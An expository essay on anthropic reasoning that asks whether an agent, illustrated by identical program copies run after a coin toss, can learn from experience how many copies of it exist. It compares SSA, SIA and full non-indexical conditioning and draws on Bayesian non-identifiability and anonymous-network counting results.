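# Whether experience can teach an agent how many copies of it exist

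## Copies, observation streams and what it means to learn

Computers can run exact duplicates of a program, and some physical theories imply that exact duplicates of people exist too. A duplicate has the same memories as the original and reasons in the same way, so it cannot tell by introspection how many others exist. Philosophers, cosmologists and machine learning theorists have each had reason to ask whether an agent that keeps observing the world and revising its beliefs in the ordinary way would eventually learn how many copies of it exist.

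A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. An operator has a thousand identical machines, numbered on the outside, and a program that can reason about its own situation. She tosses a fair coin. On heads, she starts the program only on machine 1. On tails, she starts it on all thousand. In both cases, every running machine receives the same temperature reading from one weather station each minute. The machines cannot signal to one another, and the program has no source of randomness, so all running instances go through the same states at the same time. The program has a full description of this arrangement except for the result of the toss. Every so often, it must output a probability that the coin fell tails.

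Philosophers usually tell stories of this kind about a person whose experience is duplicated with an amnesia drug. The person wakes on Monday, forgets it, and wakes again on Tuesday unaware of having woken before. A program makes a cleaner example, because it avoids some minor objections to the human version. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, a mathematical treatment of such puzzles, Barlow (2024) remarks that an experimenter could tightly control the observations of identical AIs in virtual cells and completely erase their memories.

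*Copies* of an agent are systems that have the same memories and reason in the same way, and none of them can tell from the inside which one it is. This is stricter than the everyday sense of copying software. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that anyone who duplicates such an agent must choose whether to duplicate only the weights (the numbers that training produced), the standing instructions as well, or also the entire conversation so far. Only the last choice produces copies in the strict sense, because an instance that remembers a different conversation could use that memory to help tell which one it is.

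Copies can also diverge. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, on which a measurement splits the world into branches with an experimenter in each. For a short time, until they register the result, the experimenters are in the same internal state, and each can reasonably wonder which one she is. After that, their states differ. The copies in the hall never diverge, because every machine receives the same feed for as long as it runs.

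The *copy count* of a hypothesis is the number of copies that exist if the hypothesis is true, the agent itself included: 1 for heads, 1,000 for tails. An *observation stream* is the sequence of everything one copy observes over its life, here a long list of temperatures. A *hypothesis* is an account of how the world might be, detailed enough to give every possible observation stream a probability. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence actually received is its *likelihood*. The *prior* is how probable the agent holds the hypothesis to be before that evidence, and Bayes's theorem connects the two. In terms of odds it reads:

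posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood on tails ÷ likelihood on heads)

Suppose the operator breaks her rules and adds to the feed a signal from the hall's power meter, which reads "high" nine times in ten when a thousand machines are running and one time in ten when only one is. If the program starts from the coin's even odds and sees "high", its odds on tails rise to 9 to 1. A second, independent "high" raises them to 81 to 1. An agent can therefore learn a copy count, like any other number, from things that vary with it. The rules of the hall remove every such thing. Each possible series of temperatures is exactly as probable on heads as on tails, and a short proof shows that the odds therefore never change.

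### Which machine am I?

Now suppose someone tells the program that the coin fell tails. It then knows everything about the hall but still does not know the number on its own case. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library but still does not know who or where he is. In David Lewis's stronger version, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

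A hypothesis about the world gives the number of machines running and what each receives, but not which of them is the observer. Barlow adds this by defining each complete state as a pair consisting of a possible world and the observer's location in it. The hall has two possible worlds but 1,001 pairs, one for heads and a thousand for tails. The operator, standing outside, needs only the coin's two probabilities, while the program needs a probability for every pair. Barlow argues that the axioms of probability do not determine these from the coin's probabilities, so some further principle from outside the mathematics is needed.

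One such principle attracts little dispute. If the coin fell tails, the program has no reason to think it is on machine 412 rather than machine 7, so it should give each machine one thousandth of the probability of tails. The philosopher Adam Elga defended a principle of indifference along these lines. But *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes that Elga's principle strictly applies only where the number of copies is fixed and known in advance. It divides the probability of tails among the thousand machines but does not determine how large that probability is, which two rival rules address.

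Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the agent keeps its ordinary prior for each possible world and, within each world, reasons as if it had been drawn at random from the observers in a chosen "reference class". Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the agent weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be the agent. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) describes SIA as reasoning as if one had been drawn at random from all the observers who, for all one knows, might exist.

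The names come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and have caused some confusion. In Bostrom's usage, for instance in the book chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, SIA is an extra premise that can be added to SSA, namely that your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Armstrong uses "SIA" for the two combined, as is now more common. In the hall, the two rules disagree about the odds the program should start with, before the first temperature arrives.

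Self-location complicates how an agent revises its beliefs, as well as which beliefs it starts with. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, an agent that is certain of something stays certain of it. That works for a fixed fact such as the atomic number of lead, but a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon needs to be able to lose that certainty as time passes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers now agree that the rule needs some amendment or supplement for beliefs of this sort, and there are several competing proposals. The hall mostly avoids this problem because the result of the toss and the number on the case don't change while the evidence comes in, so the program can treat them as fixed facts. An experiment that made new copies partway through would be harder to handle.

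### Where the question arose

Perry and Lewis published their arguments about self-locating belief in 1979. Their examples, the library and the mountains, leave no doubt about how many observers there are. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* introduces uncertainty about that number. After several puzzles in which every hypothesis implies the same number of people, the chapter describes the Incubator, a machine in an otherwise empty world that tosses a fair coin and creates either one man in a dark room or two men in separate dark rooms. This resembles the hall with smaller numbers, but adds beard color as a possible clue to the coin toss. The lone man has a black beard, while the pair have one black beard and one white, and each man learns the color of his own when the lights come on.

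Cosmologists reached the same question through some theories that posit a multiverse, a large collection of universes in which the cosmological constant (a number that governs how space expands) takes different values. Only a narrow range of these values permits stars, planets and observers. As Barlow explains, to judge whether our measured value is likely on such a theory, one first has to know how observers across these universes ought to reason, and the number of observers depends on the constant they are measuring. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, raised a more awkward problem. If the world is so big that every possible observation is made by someone, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against any theory of it.

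The third source is research on embedded agents, which are part of the world they are trying to understand. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, through only a screen and a controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same stuff. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is like Alexei. It exchanges actions, observations and rewards with a world that does not contain it, so the question of how many AIXIs that world contains cannot arise. Emmy's world is bigger than she is and may contain other Emmys, in which case it is unclear which inputs and outputs are hers. Demski and Garrabrant therefore list "anthropic reasoning", or reasoning that takes into account how many copies of yourself exist, among the problems of building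 world models for such agents.

They also report a proposal that the agent keep its model of the universe separate from its knowledge of itself and connect the two with a "bridging hypothesis", such as "I am machine 412" in the hall. They are not sure that this is the right structure. Each hypothesis still describes a world as if from outside, which they think may be strange for an agent that lives inside it.

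### Predicting, believing and acting

Whether the program in the hall can learn its situation depends on what "learn" means. Researchers use the word for at least three things: predicting one's own future observations well, coming to believe the true hypothesis, and coming to act as well as if one knew it. The program does the first but not the second, and may or may not do the third.

Prediction is the most modest aim. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) states that the goal in prediction is to forecast the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant also explain why a Bayesian agent can do this. Its overall forecast is an average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their priors. If the true hypothesis has prior ½, the agent gives any stream at least half the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The agent's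 total shortfall in log probability, compared with the true hypothesis, is then at most log 2, or one bit, over its whole life. Between heads and tails the shortfall is zero, because both lead to the same forecasts. The program can learn that nights are colder than days and that fronts arrive from the west, and its doubt about the coin will not make its forecasts any worse.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this kind of result to learners that are part of the universe they are learning about. Under certain assumptions, their beliefs converge to predictions indistinguishable from those of the true universe. Two universes that give a learner the same observation stream and differ only in how many copies of the learner they contain would be indistinguishable in this sense.

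An agent's beliefs can converge on the truth without improving its predictions. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) gives an example in which someone watches a fair coin tossed forever and takes every infinite sequence of heads and tails as a hypothesis. With each toss she discards the sequences that disagree with it, so her beliefs converge on the true sequence, but her forecast for the next toss remains fifty-fifty throughout. The program in the hall has the opposite problem, because it makes excellent forecasts while its belief about the coin gets no closer to the truth.

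By a classical theorem that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Doob, a Bayesian's beliefs settle on the true hypothesis if the complete data determine which hypothesis is true. Al-Najjar and Shmaya state this condition in a footnote. An infinite record of tosses meets it, because the record determines which sequence it is, but an infinite record of temperatures does not determine how many machines received it, so the theorem does not apply to the copy count. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) connects belief and prediction more closely and holds that accurate beliefs lead to accurate predictions. But those are beliefs about the future, and the number of machines need not be a fact about anyone's future observations.

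That leaves action. In reinforcement learning, where an agent receives rewards and tries to collect as much as it can, one standard criterion is asymptotic optimality. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) defines it as V\*<sub>μ</sub> − V<sup>π</sup><sub>μ</sub> → 0 for every environment μ in a given class. Here V<sup>π</sup><sub>μ</sub> is the discounted future reward that the agent's policy π can expect in μ, and V\*<sub>μ</sub> is the most that any policy could expect there. The agent need not know which environment it is in, so long as it ends up earning what it would have earned had it known. (The shortfall along the way is its regret.)

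Good prediction is often enough for choosing well. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that an agent whose forecasts become accurate in nearly all periods will, over a long enough horizon, choose almost as well as one who knows the truth. But their model assumes that the payoff in each period depends only on the agent's decision and the outcome it then observes. This assumption holds if the operator rewards the program for good temperature forecasts, and the coin is then irrelevant.

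She could instead pay a charity $1 each minute for every machine that presses a button, with a flat $100 cost to the charity in any minute when a button is pressed. All the copies press or none do, so a minute's pressing loses the charity $99 if one machine is running and gains it $900 if a thousand are. The program cares only about the charity, and the feed still shows only temperatures. (Using a charity means that all the copies want the same thing. Armstrong argues that the right decision in such cases depends on how much the copies care about one another's gains.) A program that began with even odds would expect a gain of about $400 a minute, and would press. If the coin had fallen heads and only one machine was running, the program would lose the charity $99 a minute for as long as the machine ran, because nothing in the feed would correct it.

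## One copy or a thousand with identical observations

The program in the hall goes on losing the charity money because no series of temperatures can change its odds on tails. To prove this, call the hypothesis that one copy exists H₁ and the hypothesis that a thousand exist H₁₀₀₀, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the successive readings. Under the operator's rules, every series of readings, whatever its length t, is equally probable on the two hypotheses:

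P(x₁, …, xₜ | H₁₀₀₀) = P(x₁, …, xₜ | H₁)

When reading xₜ arrives, Bayes's theorem multiplies the current odds on a thousand copies by this ratio:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, H₁₀₀₀) ÷ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, H₁)

The probability of a reading given the earlier ones is the probability of the series with that reading divided by the probability of the series without it. Both probabilities are the same on H₁₀₀₀ as on H₁, so the likelihood ratio for each new reading is 1, and the odds between the hypotheses stay the same for as long as the program runs.

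The proof holds for any readings, even a year of snow, that are as probable with one machine running as with a thousand. More computing power would not help the program learn how many are running. If the program could choose what to look at, the same proof would apply however it pointed its camera, as long as the images were equally probable on both hypotheses.

It matters that all the machines in the hall share one feed, so that one machine records a series only if all of them do. If each had its own noisy sensor, "this machine recorded the series" and "some machine recorded the series" would be different evidence, and the second would be more probable with a thousand machines than with one.

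A program with a neutral prior starts at 1 to 1, while a program that believes the operator's coin is biased starts at 99 to 1 in favor of a thousand copies. After a million readings, which take nearly two years, the first program still gives a thousand copies a probability of 50%, and the second still gives it 99%. Pooling their data would not change either probability, because they already have the same data.

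Bayesians who start with very different probabilities usually converge as they see more evidence. If the feed included the power meter, each "low" reading would divide a program's odds on a thousand copies by nine. Five in a row would divide them by 59,049, and both programs would then give a thousand copies a probability below 0.2%. Even a much weaker clue would bring their probabilities together given enough readings, but the temperatures don't change the odds at all.

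### What SIA and SSA change

So far the programs have started from the coin's odds. The self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) may adjust those odds before the programs receive the first temperature.

With a fair coin, SIA gives equal weight to each of the hall's 1,001 pairs of a world and a location. A thousand of these are tails pairs, so tails gets a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, which multiplies the odds of tails by 1,000. SSA, with a reference class that contains only exact copies, gives the heads pair a probability of 1/2 and each of the thousand tails pairs 1/2,000, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. When a temperature arrives, both rules multiply every pair's probability by the same number, so after rescaling to a total of 1, each program's probabilities are the same as before.

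The SIA factor does not compound. A program that recalculates its odds after a week must start again from the coin, count a thousand running machines against one, and get 1,000 to 1 as before. The factor also does not settle disagreements. If the neutral program and the confident program both adopt SIA, their odds become 1,000 to 1 and 99,000 to 1, which still differ by a factor of 99. Two programs that agree about the coin but follow different rules will also disagree forever, one at 50% and the other at 99.9%.

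SSA can shift the odds too if the reference class is wider. Suppose the class also includes ten other programs that run in the building whichever way the coin falls. The copies then make up 1 of 11 members on heads and 1,000 of 1,010 on tails, so learning that it is a copy should shift an agent's odds toward tails by a factor of about 11. This shift also happens once, before the agent receives any temperature reading, and its size depends on the choice of reference class.

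A defender of SIA might reply that the program has observed that it is running. But at least one copy runs however the coin lands, so an outsider who hears only that some copy is running learns nothing about the toss. An outsider who picks one of the thousand machines at random and finds it running does learn something, because that machine was certain to be running on tails but had only a one in a thousand chance of running on heads. Under SIA, the program should in effect treat its own existence like the random pick. The feed can't settle whether that is right, because the dispute is about how to reason.

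*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, which defends SIA, considers a "crazy theory" on which each planet has 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ copies of itself on "other planes". SIA multiplies the odds on this theory by a factor of about that size, and if the other planes never affect ours, no later observation can lower the odds. The paper's answer is that a theory with so many copies may deserve a prior tiny enough to cancel the factor. If so, the odds depend on the prior and the factor, neither of which comes from observation.

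The program lacks ordinary evidence about how the coin fell, so its difficulty can't all be blamed on the strangeness of self-location. *Against Self-Location* (2024) separates "pure" self-locating uncertainty, where all the places one might be lie in the same possible world, from a superficial kind, where they lie in different worlds. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because she wakes only once, and waking at seven and waking at nine belong to different possible worlds. A program that knows the coin fell tails and wonders which machine it is on has the pure kind. But the result of the toss is a question about which world is actual, and the operator can answer it by counting the machines in the hall. Some philosophers doubt that exact duplicates amount to more than one observer, but there would still be a thousand machines to count.

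### The sum of two unknowns

Statisticians often deal with quantities that their data cannot determine. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know the weights of two parcels that are tied together, so the scale shows only the total. Ann expects each parcel to weigh 5 kg, while Ben expects the red one to weigh 8 kg and the blue one 2 kg. Both treat the weights as independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg. After thousands of weighings, they are both sure that the total is 12 kg.

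Both had expected a total of 10 kg, and Bayes's theorem divides the extra 2 kg equally between the parcels. Ann now expects 6 kg and 6 kg, and Ben expects 9 kg and 3 kg. The standard deviation for each parcel has fallen from 1 kg to about 0.7 kg, but more weighings will not reduce it further. They have learned nothing about the difference between the parcels. Ann still expects a difference of zero and Ben still expects 6 kg, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 kg. The copy count in the hall is like this difference.

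Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the general definition. Split the unknowns into θ₁ and θ₂, and let y be the data. Then θ₂ is non-identifiable if

p(θ₂ | θ₁, y) = p(θ₂ | θ₁)

which means that, for someone who already knew θ₁, the data would add nothing about θ₂. This holds exactly when the likelihood depends on θ₁ alone. For the parcels, θ₁ is the total and θ₂ the difference. In the hall, θ₁ is whatever governs the weather and θ₂ is the number of machines.

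An agent can still apply Bayes's theorem in such cases, but statisticians have disagreed about how much this helps. San Martín and González (2010) cite Dennis Lindley's remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" as an example of the controversy. The remark is true in the sense that a proper prior always yields a posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, answers that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) explains that, with a great deal of data, the posterior concentrates around a ridge of values that fit equally well, here all the pairs of weights that add up to 12 kg, and the prior still determines how belief is spread along the ridge.

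In *Uncertain identification*, the economists Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020) prove a result very close to the one about the hall. They compare two models of the labor market. One assumes that employers' demand for labor does not respond to wages. The other assumes only that higher wages do not raise demand or reduce the supply of workers. Either model can reproduce any pattern of variation in wages and employment. The paper proves that if models are indistinguishable in this way and start with the same prior over the patterns the data might show, then the models' probabilities "are never updated" by the data.

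Without a shared prior, the temperature readings can be evidence about the number of machines. Suppose the operator chose the hall's site and the number of machines together instead of tossing a coin. The program thinks that someone planning to run a thousand machines would prefer a cold place, where cooling is cheap, so it gives a cold climate a probability of 80% if there are a thousand machines and 50% if there is one. Once a few years of readings have settled that the climate is cold, its odds on a thousand have risen from 1 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, or 62%. Further readings don't change the odds, because they are evidence about the number of machines only through the climate, which the program now knows.

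*Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (2020) describes this kind of learning as indirect, since the data bear on one parameter and the prior connects that parameter to another. Sosa and colleagues likewise warn that a non-identifiable parameter can have a posterior different from its prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that in some models the prior can fully identify a parameter that classical statistics would count as unidentified. If operators always put a thousand machines in cold places and single machines in warm ones, and the program knew this, it could work out the number of machines from a thermometer. Evidence for a physical theory that implies a copy count could work in a similar way. The program can't learn the count this way in the original hall, because the coin has nothing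 to do with the weather.

Some researchers try to avoid relying on the prior, since even unlimited data cannot remove its influence. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that a policy chosen with a single prior depends on the part of that prior that data cannot revise, even in the limit. One approach it considers is to use every prior that fits the model's assumptions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on what can be learned from data, then uses it to derive a posterior for the set of answers that remain possible. For Ann and Ben, that set is much narrower than at the start, containing only the pairs of weights that add up to 12 kg, but for the program it is still "one or a thousand".

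### Lists, messages and shared resources

The simplest way for an agent to learn how many copies of it are running is to read a reliable list of running processes. The list can't show a thousand copies if only one is running, so reading it once is enough to tell the two cases apart.

An agent can also learn about its copies from a message. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* discusses Adam Elga's story of Dr. Evil, who reads a message from an organization called the PDF saying that it has made an exact duplicate of him. Elga assumes that the PDF is known to have the technology, and argues that the reader should then be unsure whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate. A more suspicious reader would ask how often the PDF bluffs. If it sends such messages nine times in ten when it has made a duplicate and one time in ten when it hasn't, the message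 multiplies the odds on a duplicate by nine. The duplicate reads the same words and reasons in the same way, so the two remain exact copies while both learn that there are probably two of them. The program in the hall can't learn how many copies there are because it would see the same things if it were alone.

Messages between the copies don't always reveal how many there are. Suppose the operator connects the thousand machines in a ring, with a one-way cable from each to the next. In the first round, every program sends the number 1. In each later round, it adds one to the number it just received and sends the result. Each machine therefore receives the number 10 in round ten. On heads, there is only one machine, and the operator plugs its output cable into its own input. It also receives the number 10 in round ten, so the program can't tell whether its messages come from a neighbor or from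 itself.

Computer scientists have studied this problem in networks of identical devices. Michail, Chatzigiannakis and Spirakis (2012), in *Naming and Counting in Anonymous Unknown Dynamic Networks*, use ring-shaped networks to show that identical devices without randomness cannot in general count themselves unless one of them starts out different. Di Luna and Viglietta (2022), in *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks*, show that such devices can learn only proportions. If a third of the devices begin with a red flag, they can all learn that fraction, but not whether it means one device in three or 300 in 900.

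Marking one machine is enough to change this. In the ring, the marked machine can send out a token, each of the others can add one to it, and the token returns with the total. Di Luna and Viglietta's algorithm works even if the connections change unpredictably from round to round, so long as the network stays connected, and it takes fewer than 3,000 rounds for a thousand machines. The result also depends on how the lone machine is wired on heads. If its cable led nowhere, it would receive no messages and could infer at once that it was alone.

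Chance meetings can also break the symmetry. *A survey of size counting in population protocols* (Doty and Eftekhari, 2021) describes a simple method for identical agents that meet in random pairs. Each agent begins with one token. When two agents with tokens meet, one gives all its tokens to the other. Eventually one agent holds all the tokens, and the other agents pass its total among themselves. For a thousand agents, this takes roughly a million meetings. The method works because chance makes one agent the sender and the other the receiver in every meeting, so the agents soon stop being exact copies.

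*Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* (Berenbrink, Elsässer and colleagues, 2026) extends exact counting to agents that can meet only along the links of an unknown network, with one agent marked as leader. The agents eventually settle on the right number, but the paper proves that no method can reliably compute the number and then stop, with or without a leader. In the token scheme, an agent with a total of 600 may have the final answer, or it may still have 400 more agents to count.

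Copies that never communicate may still compete for a limited resource. Suppose each copy writes one gigabyte a day to a shared disk that holds 10,000 gigabytes. One copy would take 27 years to fill it, and a thousand would take ten days, so a copy that finds free space on day eleven can rule out a thousand copies. It can do this only if it knows the size of the disk and how much each copy writes. If it knows neither, a disk that fills in ten days might be a large one shared by many copies or a small one used by a single copy.

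This is non-identifiability again, with a product or ratio in place of a sum. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) gives a simple example in which someone sees only a noisy record of a hidden yes-or-no variable. Even an infinite record determines only the product of two quantities, one measuring how lopsided the hidden variable is and the other how noisy the record is. Good prior information about either quantity would separate the two.

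Bacteria have a version of the same problem. In a process called quorum sensing, many species release a signaling molecule and change their behavior when its concentration passes a threshold. More cells produce a higher concentration, other things being equal. But *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* reports Redfield's rival view that outside the laboratory the concentration mostly reflects how quickly the molecules drift away. *Intra-Species Bacterial Quorum Sensing Studied at Single Cell Level* describes experiments in which a single bacterium, confined in a tiny space, could trigger the response that normally requires many cells.

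### What a long silence is worth

Now suppose that the weather station keeps a log of requests and all the running copies can read it. If a thousand copies exist, the log has a 0.01 probability of showing a trace of a second copy on any given day, independent of other days. If only one exists, this never happens. All the copies see the same log, so they stay identical.

A single trace would settle the matter immediately, because it is impossible on H₁. Silence works more slowly. A day without a trace has probability 0.99 on H₁₀₀₀ and 1 on H₁, so after t silent days

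odds on a thousand = starting odds × 0.99ᵗ

The odds halve about every 69 days. The table gives the probability of a thousand copies for the neutral program, the confident program, and a program that starts from a fair coin and applies SIA.

| Days without a trace | Starting odds 1 to 1 | Starting odds 99 to 1 | Starting odds 1,000 to 1 (SIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 27% | 97% | 99.7% |
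| 365 | 2.5% | 72% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 4% |

The confident program reaches even odds after 458 days without a trace, and the SIA program after 688. Their starting points delay them, but all three programs are converging on the same answer, which they would never do with temperatures alone. If there are a thousand copies, the programs will probably detect a trace sooner than this, since the average wait for one is 100 days and the chance of a whole year without one is 2.6%.

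However, the two hypotheses now differ in more than the number of copies. One is that there are a thousand copies *and* that they leave traces in the log at a certain rate, and the silence is evidence against that combination. If we add a third hypothesis, that there are a thousand copies whose requests never show up in the log, and give each of the three a probability of one third, the probability of a thousand copies starts at 67%. As the silent days go by, it falls toward 50% but no lower, because silence is just as likely with a thousand copies that leave no traces as with one copy.

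Traces are open to the same doubt. If a faulty log shows a false trace on one day in a thousand when only one copy is running, then a trace multiplies the odds on a thousand copies by about ten and no longer settles the question by itself. More generally, any account in which a thousand copies send one another messages has a counterpart in which a single machine is attached to a device that generates the same messages with the same probabilities. The program may reasonably think such a device far less likely than a thousand copies, but it has to start with that belief, because both accounts predict the same messages.

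## Copies that each flip their own coins

The program cannot learn the number of machines from the temperatures because every machine receives the same ones. Suppose the operator gives each machine its own coin-flipping device, so each program sees its own series of heads and tails. A thousand machines will produce many different series rather than one, so any particular series, such as heads, tails, tails, is more likely to appear somewhere in the hall. Perhaps a program could use the series it sees to work out how many copies of it exist.

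*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) examines this idea with people instead of programs. In its thought experiment, you are one of an unknown number of subjects, and you think every total from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject goes alone into a room, flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result, which in your case is HTT.

One way to update is to condition on the fact that someone in the experiment recorded HTT. There are eight possible sequences, so each subject has a 7/8 chance of recording something else, and

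P(someone records HTT | n subjects) = 1 − (7/8)ⁿ

This is 0.125 for one subject and 0.931 for twenty. Multiplying by the prior of 1/20 and rescaling so that the twenty probabilities sum to 1 gives a posterior of 0.0093 for one subject and 0.0690 for twenty. A group of twenty is now more than seven times as probable as a single subject.

Neal rejects this answer for two reasons. You had to record some sequence, and any of the other seven would have led to the same posterior, so it is hard to see how the flips could be evidence about the number of subjects. On the other hand, the fact that the experimenters recruited you at all should favor large groups, and by more than this calculation allows. If they chose from a pool of M people, your chance of selection was n/M, which is twenty times as high for a group of twenty as for a group of one. Your chance of then flipping HTT was 1/8 regardless.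 The posterior is therefore proportional to n, and because the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210,

P(n subjects | you were recruited and recorded HTT) = n/210

or 0.0048 for one subject and 0.0952 for twenty. All the evidence comes from your recruitment, and the flips add nothing.

Barlow calls facts like "someone recorded HTT" improper conditioning events. This one follows from "I recorded HTT" but is weaker, and an observer who knows the stronger fact should condition on that. The weaker facts also overlap. In a group of twenty, someone probably recorded HTT, someone else probably recorded HHH, and so on, so the eight probabilities add up to about 7.4 instead of 1. That total is the expected number of different sequences in the group. It is also the factor by which the faulty calculation favored a group of twenty over a group of one.

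### "Someone with my memories exists"

Neal nevertheless thinks that "someone" is enough, as long as the description of that person is complete. Under *full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC), you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, but not on the further claim that this person is you. That claim is indexical, meaning that it takes a word like "I", "here" or "now" to express.

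In the experiment, you know much more about yourself than the results of three coin flips, including your age, hair color, school and opinions. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given subject matches you in all these ways. The probability that a given subject matches you and also flips HTT is ε/8. With n subjects, the probability that at least one does so is almost nε/8, because there is almost no chance that two do. This is proportional to n, so the posterior probability of n subjects is again n/210.

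The same approximation explains why FNC usually agrees with SSA and SIA combined. Neal uses "SIA" in Bostrom's sense; Armstrong calls the combination SIA. Suppose a hypothesis implies that there are N observers who might have had your memories, each with probability ε. SIA multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by N, and SSA multiplies them by ε, the chance that an observer drawn at random has your memories, so together they multiply the odds by Nε. FNC uses the probability that at least one of the N observers has your memories, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is very close to Nε when Nε is small. Neal prefers FNC because it needs no reference class, and he considers the other two rules ad hoc.

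The approximation fails when Nε is not small. Neal therefore restricts the argument to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with identical memories. For human observers, such a universe can still be far larger than the observable universe.

Neal supports the result with a story that involves neither duplicates nor amnesia. A sailor who visits two women, each in a different port, tosses a coin. On tails, he has a child with each woman. On heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port is listed first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't yet read. You are his child and know all this, but you haven't seen the book either. Your mother was certain to have his child on tails but had only a 1/2 chance of doing so on heads, so the odds are 2 to 1 that you have a half-sibling. FNC gives the same odds, because someone with your particular life was twice as likely to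 exist on tails.

A critic might object that your mother existed before the toss and could have remained childless, whereas you could never have observed your own nonexistence. Neal answers that you and your mother now have the same information, so you should reach the same conclusion.

### A shift that the program can predict

The programs in the hall begin with identical memories, so only their private coin flips set them apart. Armstrong (2019) uses a case of this kind in *Anthropics* to argue that FNC is inconsistent.

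Suppose each program has seen k flips. A lone program produces any given series with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With a thousand programs, the probability that at least one produces it is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰. FNC therefore multiplies the odds on a thousand copies by

[1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰] ÷ 2⁻ᵏ

As in Neal's experiment, this is the expected number of different series that the whole group produces. The table starts from a fair coin. Its last column assumes a thousand programs are running and gives the average number that see a particular series if at least one does.

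| Flips remembered | FNC odds on a thousand copies | Probability of a thousand copies | Programs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 500 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 31 |
| 10 | 638 to 1 | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| 20 | nearly 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1.0 |

At first, each flip doubles the odds in favor of a thousand programs over one. A thousand programs are almost certain to produce every short series, while a lone program's chance of producing a given series halves with each flip. From about ten flips on, there are more possible series than programs, and the odds level off at 1,000 to 1, the same as SIA gives before any flips.

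The result doesn't depend on which series the program sees, so the program can do the calculation before its first flip. At that point, the probability under FNC that there are a thousand copies is 50%, because someone with the program's current memories exists whichever way the operator's coin landed. But the program also knows that after twenty flips it will put that probability at 99.9%, whatever the results.

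This violates conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If one observation can raise the probability, another must therefore be able to lower it. Readings from the hall's power meter satisfy this principle. The program starts from even odds and expects a "high" half the time, which would raise its probability for a thousand machines to 90%, and a "low" half the time, which would reduce it to 10%. The average is 50%, the same as its starting probability.

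Suppose an outsider who considers one program and a thousand equally likely asks whether anyone in the hall got heads on their first flip. The answer is almost certainly yes with a thousand programs, and yes half the time with one, so she expects a yes with probability 3/4. A yes would raise her probability for a thousand programs to 2/3, and a no would reduce it almost to zero, which again averages 1/2. But a program that flips tails doesn't know that nobody flipped heads. It conditions on "someone flipped tails" instead, and also moves up to 2/3. Each program therefore updates only on the question it already knows has the answer yes, so it never makes the downward update that a no would give the outsider.

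A reader's comment under *Anthropics* considers what would happen if the programs had agreed in advance that only those with heads would guess how many were running. Over many repetitions, 2/3 of the runs in which anyone guessed would have a thousand programs. FNC gives the right probability for that arrangement, but the program made no such agreement and would have guessed after tails too.

The shift can begin later than the first flip. Armstrong (2018), in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, describes a version in which both hypotheses imply many copies. With a thousand copies on heads and a million on tails, the programs will almost certainly produce every possible series of five flips either way, so the odds are still even after five flips. They reach 1.6 to 1 in favor of tails after ten flips, 33 to 1 after fifteen and about 645 to 1 after twenty, and they approach 1,000 to 1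 with further flips. A program could also calculate these odds in advance.

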